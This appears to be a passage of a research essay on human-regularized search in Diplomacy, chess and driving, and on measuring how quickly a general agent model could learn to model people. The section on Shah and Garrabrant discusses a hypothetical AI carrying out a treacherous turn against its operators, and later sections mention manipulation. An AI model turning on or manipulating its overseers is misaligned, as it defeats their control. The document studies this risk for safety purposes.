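In Diplomacy, search with a λ of 0.1 predicted people's orders about as well as imitation alone and scored 1.4 times as much. With a λ of 0.001, it scored higher and predicted orders better than search without human data in its formula. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders. The approach also works in chess, where a little search raised the accuracy of the Maia model trained on players rated 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia less accurate, but they used the settings of an ordinary engine, which give too little weight to human habit.

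Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used this kind of search throughout self-play in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Their agent, Diplodocus, models other players as having a range of λ values, from players who act mostly from habit to those who plan carefully, and plays with a low λ itself. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one agent and six people.

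| Agent | Use of human data | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchored self-play, higher λ | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchored self-play, lower λ | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to beat an imitation of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the order of the top three agents is uncertain, but DORA was clearly behind. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

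### Driving

Jacob and colleagues use the four-way stop, a coordination game, as an example of why a machine should follow the local convention rather than its own solution. In 2024, Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied the anchoring idea to simulated driving and found that human data made self-play policies more compatible with human drivers.

In 2025, researchers at Apple reported the opposite approach. They trained a driving policy without any human driving data, using 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. The policy beat earlier systems on three benchmarks, including tests among recorded human traffic.

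This is a weaker counterexample to Diplomacy than it appears, because many road conventions are settled in advance. A map with lane directions shows which side to drive on, so the simulator already gives the agent some knowledge of human customs. Tests with replayed recordings also can't show whether a person would have understood what the car was about to do, because the recorded drivers can't react. The two projects used different simulators and tests, and their results don't show how much human data would add to self-play on GIGAFLOW's scale.

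### A test with a known answer

Interpretability methods are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary network. Human-regularized search could provide a test case where the answer is known. Researchers could choose the habits and values for a simple game like the corridor, combine them into action probabilities, and train a single network to reproduce those probabilities. They would then know exactly how much the habits and the values each contribute to every choice.

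With λ at 1, the network should step left 23% of the time. If a method has correctly identified the human part, removing that part should raise the figure to 73%. Removing the general part instead should lower it from 23% to 10%. Researchers could repeat this at several values of λ and check whether the method's estimate of the general part changes in proportion to 1/λ. A network might store only the combined answer, in which case a good method should find no separable parts.

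Diplodocus is a more realistic test. Its policy network learns to propose the actions that anchored search selects, so both influences end up in one network. Diplodocus-Low, Diplodocus-High and the version of DORA that Bakhtin and colleagues retrained for comparison share an architecture, which makes them useful reference models for a crosscoder. However, the two influences are less cleanly separated than in the corridor, because an imitation of people also includes whatever people do for sensible reasons, and the values in Diplodocus are calculated on the assumption that human-like play will follow.

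### Matilda

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), a chess system, keeps the two parts separate in another way. It starts with a frozen copy of Maia-3, a network trained to predict human moves. Maia-3 proposes 16 likely moves, the engine Stockfish searches them, and a small network learns from human games how much to raise or lower each move's probability. Before training, the small network changes nothing, so Matilda's predictions are initially identical to Maia-3's.

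The search improves predictions most for very strong players. Compared with Maia-3, Matilda reduced prediction error by about 0.5% for players rated 2500 to 2600, by 12% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and by 22% for those above 3000. A version trained on the same kind of data without Stockfish's evaluations improved by only about 0.5% for players rated above 2800, so extra training is not the main reason for the improvement. The evaluations were most useful where Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical mistake that the player avoided.

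In Go, search improved predictions of professionals' moves but not amateurs'. It helped about as much with games from 2014 and 2015 as with games from 2025. The earlier professionals couldn't have memorised the moves of today's engines, so they probably worked out good moves themselves. A network must therefore learn some general planning to predict an expert, even if all its training data comes from people.

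Some of that data does not come from people. Carlson found that openly labelled programs and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up between 76% and 98% of the unfiltered data for players rated above 3000. Anyone training a human-data reference on online games has to remove these accounts' games first, or the reference's "human" features may partly describe engines.

Matilda is a less suitable known answer than the λ formula. Researchers can switch off the engine's evaluations exactly, but the network learned from people how to use them, so doing this also removes some of its knowledge of people. Carlson tested only prediction, so we don't know whether Matilda would make a good partner in a cooperative game.

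### Knowledge of people or practice with strangers?

In Overcooked, an agent can do well with human partners by watching and adapting, so its success is only weak evidence that it has human-specific knowledge. Success in Hanabi and Diplomacy is stronger evidence, because people use conventions that an agent would be unlikely to find by chance. Even so, off-belief learning came close to the best agents in Hanabi without using human data.

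Training two agents with equally skilled and equally erratic partners could test Carroll and colleagues' alternative explanation. One partner would imitate people. The other would be the same imitation with its conventions reversed, so that a hint people use for the newest card would refer to the oldest. If the agents then did equally well with people, the benefit would come from practice with a difficult partner and not from knowledge of human conventions.

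A linear probe could not tell these two agents apart, because if it can decode "people would mean the newest card" from one network, a probe with its signs flipped can decode the same label from the other. Causal interventions are more informative, especially if researchers separate an agent's first meeting with a partner from later ones. Before the partner has done anything, the agent can rely only on what it has already learned. In Mon-Williams and colleagues' Overcooked experiment, probes could decode the partner's speed only later in an episode, which suggests that the agent was adapting to its partner.

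In the corridor, researchers could remove either the agent's knowledge of the convention or its memory of the current partner. These are the expected average scores over ten meetings.

| Agent | Undamaged | Convention removed | Memory of partner removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the convention and adapts | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Only adapts | 9.5 | 9.5 | 5.0 |

The agents' undamaged scores are so close that a small study could easily miss the difference, but the interventions separate the agents clearly. The partners in such a test should keep to one side whatever the agent does, because real people would start stepping out of its way, as they did in Carroll and colleagues' kitchen experiments, and this would hide the damage.

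## How quickly a general agent model can be turned into a model of people

In the corridor, an agent that only adapts to its partner does nearly as well over ten meetings as one that already knows which side people keep to. A test before the first meeting would correctly show that the adapting agent doesn't know the convention, but the result would be out of date after one meeting. The same could happen with a much more capable system, so overseers also need to know how much a network would have to learn before it could predict people well.

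### Shah's argument

When Shah and Garrabrant discussed AI that does science without modeling people, Shah granted that such a system looks safer at first. To carry out a treacherous turn, a system has to model its operators, and this one knows very little about them. His argument that the protection wouldn't last has four premises:

1. The system has goals.
2. More resources would help it reach them, which gives it a reason to learn about the world outside its task.
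3. That world contains people.
4. A far more capable system than today's could learn about people very quickly.

If all four are true, a clean audit protects the operators only until the system starts looking around.

Shah thought the first premise was reasonable to worry about, but was less sure it was reasonable to assume. The second premise can also fail. Hubinger hoped that a STEM AI trained in a sandbox would never consider anything outside it, and a Go program receives no evidence that anything exists outside the game. The third premise is hard to dispute. Experiments can already provide some evidence about the fourth.

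Garrabrant replied that he would use such a system to get a technology that makes a safer plan possible, not run it forever. His example, which he called silly, was to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, invent a way to scan brains, and run a huge number of simulated people who work on problems together. Shah agreed that nobody needs the most capable system that physics allows, but neither knew how capable a system the example would take. Garrabrant also conceded that the plan in a sense postpones the problem, since human values have to enter at some point.

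His reply works only if a system can be capable enough to be useful and still slow to learn about people. That depends partly on how much the system must learn to turn a general agent model into a model of people.

### Distance in bits

One way to measure this distance is to train a network on human behaviour one observation at a time and add up its mistakes. Before each observation, the network gives a probability to everything the person might do. The cost of what the person actually does is −log₂ of its probability, so an action with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits. The network then trains on that observation and predicts the next. The total is

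L = Σ −log₂ p(action i, after training on actions 1 to i − 1)

This is called the code length, because a sender would need that many bits to transmit the actions to a receiver with an identical network. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019) used it to compare how fast language models learn new tasks, which a score at the end of training doesn't show. *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines one network's information advantage over another as the difference between their code lengths on the same data.

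An exact calculation would require retraining the network for every new observation. Researchers therefore train on blocks of data, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes, and score each block with the network trained on the earlier ones.

Suppose researchers have 10,000 recorded choices by people in the simulated building, each among four options. The best possible network needs 1 bit per choice, because people are partly unpredictable. The invented figures below are for three networks of the same design.

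| Starting network | Bits per choice, first 100 | Next 900 | Next 9,000 | Total bits | Bits above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.40 | 14,510 | 4,510 |
| Trained on physics only | 1.90 | 1.70 | 1.30 | 13,420 | 3,420 |
| Trained on non-human agents | 1.40 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 11,165 | 1,165 |

The last column shows each network's distance from a model of people. The network trained on agents is about a third as far away as the one trained on physics, so most of what the physics network lacked was knowledge of agents in general.

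Researchers should also compute the distance separately for scenes that show distinctively human behavior, such as trying the door handle a second time. Otherwise, thousands of scenes with sensible detours through the garden will make the agent network look closer to people than it is.

Zhang and colleagues did a similar calculation for photographs. They found that about a quarter of the information a network uses to tell animals apart also helps it tell vehicles apart, and the rest is specific to animals. They did not apply the measure to human behaviour. Their results also show why a single test score can mislead. They first trained one copy of an image network on colour-distorted versions of the test photographs and another on a large general collection. The copy trained on distorted photographs scored higher after 100 examples of the real task (71.9% to 58.9%), but the copy trained on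 the general collection scored higher after 10,000 (91.8% to 84.6%).

The number of bits depends on the method used to estimate it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reports that this kind of estimate of what a network has learned is typically several times larger than one from a more elaborate code. Comparisons between networks are therefore more trustworthy than the totals.

Code length measures learning in observations, not hours, and a fast system could process 10,000 observations in seconds. Shah's system could also choose what to observe, so it might learn more than it would from a fixed set of recordings. To test Garrabrant's reply, researchers could repeat the measurement with increasingly large networks. If the distance shrinks as the networks grow, a useful system is less likely to learn about people slowly.

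### A head start on gambles

The idea of giving a network a head start on human behaviour goes back at least to Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. They had too few human choices to train a network well, so they first trained it to reproduce the predictions of BEAST, a psychological theory of how people choose between gambles, on about 100,000 invented problems. They then trained it further on real choices.

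On a competition dataset of 90 problems, the network's typical error in predicting how many people would choose a gamble was 7 percentage points. The theory alone was off by 10 points, and a network that learned only from the human data was off by 27. On a much larger dataset, training on about 100 problems gave a typical error of 13 points with the head start and 20 without it. With all 10,400 training problems, both errors were just under 10 points.

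Measuring the distance from a general agent model to a model of people would require a curve like this, but this network started with human-specific knowledge. BEAST includes human tendencies such as expecting the worst outcome and avoiding immediate regret. Bourgin and colleagues asked whether a simpler source, such as expected utility, would be enough. Starting from expected utility would come close to measuring that distance.

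The small network that Zhu and colleagues trained on arithmetic was a better starting point, since it had seen no human choices. Besides predicting choices between gambles, its activations explained 95.5% of the variation in one large set of choices between sooner and later payments, compared with 21.1% for an untrained copy. But when they scrambled the answers in its training equations, the figure was still 80.1%, so much of the benefit came from familiarity with the numbers rather than from learning to calculate what an option is worth. They also fitted the final regression to large sets of human choices, so the results don't show how few would have been enough.

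### Twenty games of chess

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) adapted the chess network Maia to individual players. This raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points but took thousands of games per player. With 1,000 games, the adapted network did worse than the original.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the number of games needed per player to 20 with a method called Maia4All. They first trained Maia-2 further on a varied set of frequent players, called prototypes, and gave each prototype a list of numbers describing how that person plays. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar prototypes and averages their numbers. Training on the new player's games then adjusts only this average.

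With 20 games, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 53.2%. Adapting Maia-2 directly, without prototypes, reached only 51.9%. The matching network also picked out the right player from 1,100 candidates 89% of the time, using about 20 games.

Maia-2 had already learned from an enormous number of human games, and *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) puts the requirement at about 2,500 more games for each prototype. This result therefore doesn't show that networks can learn about people almost instantly. Maia4All measures how quickly a model of people in general can be turned into a model of one person, which is probably much faster than turning a general agent model into a model of people. The 2026 paper also objects that accuracy ignores how much human decisions vary. Code length avoids this problem because it scores the probability of every move, not just the most likely one.

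A more relevant experiment would start from Leela, which was trained without human games, and train it on increasing numbers of human games. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues compared starting from different versions of Maia with starting from random weights. Random weights did much worse, while the choice of Maia version hardly mattered. They did not report a start from Leela, so their results can't show how much of Maia's advantage comes from general chess skill and how much from having learned how humans play.

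### Half an hour of driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing test. Self-play was anchored to a network that imitates a small amount of human driving, much as Diplodocus was anchored to human play. The self-play came to about 63 years of simulated driving, and the reward covered only reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

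The table shows how often each policy caused a collision among recorded human traffic.

| Human driving data | Imitation system | Self-play with human data |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 52 days | 1.6% | – |

Training with self-play and 30 minutes of human driving data worked better than training on 52 days of human driving data without self-play. Adding the 30 minutes of data to self-play also made the policy drive more like a person. With self-play alone, the cars reached their destinations in 38 steps on average, often by squeezing through narrow gaps. After the human data was added, they kept more distance, gave way at junctions and took 64 steps on average.

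This supports Shah's fourth premise, at least for one narrow skill. An agent that can already drive needs very little human data to learn to drive as people do. However, the policy learned to drive and to drive like people at the same time, while Shah's system would learn about people after it had become capable. The self-play also used some human data, because the cars' starting positions and destinations came from recordings of real traffic.

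Avoiding collisions also differs from predicting people. On a standard measure of how realistic the driving looks, 30 minutes of human data raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data didn't raise it further. The imitation system reached 0.755. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the imitation they used as an anchor limited the score. It is also possible that half an hour is enough to learn caution and a normal pace, but not the rest of how people drive.

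### Habits in one game or people in general?

A policy can learn to give way at junctions without learning anything about flattery. Its learning curve for driving can flatten after half an hour while it remains almost as far from a broad model of people as when it started. For anyone worried about manipulation, that remaining distance matters more than how quickly the policy learns to drive.

Code length can measure this too, because the data used for scoring can come from a different task than the training data. Researchers could train one copy of an agent network on human driving and another on driving by equally clumsy programs, then compare their code lengths on human gambles or human chess. If the first copy has a shorter code length, it has learned something about people that isn't specific to driving. Without the second copy, researchers couldn't distinguish this knowledge from what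 the network learned about mistakes in general.

The evidence on breadth comes from language models, which were already trained on a great deal of text about people. *General Social Agents* (2025) writes theories of behaviour into a model's instructions, adjusts them to fit human data, and tests the result on related settings not used in the adjustment. The method is meant to predict people in new situations, but within the same broad domain. Most of Oh and Gobet's models did poorly on new experiments, which suggests that even a model trained on so much human text can learn what people do in familiar tasks without becoming a broad model of people.

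Oh and Gobet also describe GeCCo, a system in which a language model sees examples and then writes psychological models as computer code, without any change to its weights. These psychological models matched or outperformed Centaur. A capable system could therefore learn about people in ways that fine-tuning doesn't measure, and it could be closer to a model of people than its learning curve suggests.

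### When a head start slows learning

General knowledge of agents could also make people harder to learn about. Suppose a network has trained only on efficient programs and expects people to behave the same way. In effect, it has watched 100 agents at a jammed door and seen one of them try the handle twice. If 80% of people do so, its estimate after watching n people is

(1 + 0.8n) / (100 + n)

The agent network's estimate of the probability of a second try starts at 1% and takes 164 people to reach 50%. A network with no expectations starts at 50% and reaches 75% after ten people. When a second try occurs, the agent network's loss is 6.6 bits if it gave that try a probability of 1%, while the other network's loss is 1 bit at the start. The agent network would still predict ordinary detours far better, so the total loss could hide the problem.

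Real networks can learn faster than this. If a network detects that people are a new kind of agent, it can discard many of its old expectations at once. Training on a wider range of agents should also help, as it did with ToMnet. If the network had in effect been trained on only ten agents, one of which had tried twice, it would take 14 people to reach 50%.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that assuming goals and beliefs can make predictions of people's behaviour worse. Its method, ROTE, has a language model write short programs that could have produced the moves seen so far, then predicts the next move with the programs that fit best. In a grid world, ROTE predicted people's moves significantly better than AutoToM, which infers goals and beliefs, and about as well as human observers did. But the participants were following routines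 the researchers had given them, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", which favours a method that looks for routines. Human observers did better than ROTE on some tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

*Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (2026) reports that a Gemma model already post-trained for reasoning was hard to train further on records of human actions. Language models already tend to predict that people will act more rationally than they do, and training for reasoning may have strengthened that tendency. The model's design or the training settings could equally explain the difficulty.

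Comparing agent networks that differ only in how rational their training agents were could settle this. If strong expectations of rationality slow learning, the network trained on perfect planners should have the longest code length of these on human habits, perhaps longer than the physics-only network's.
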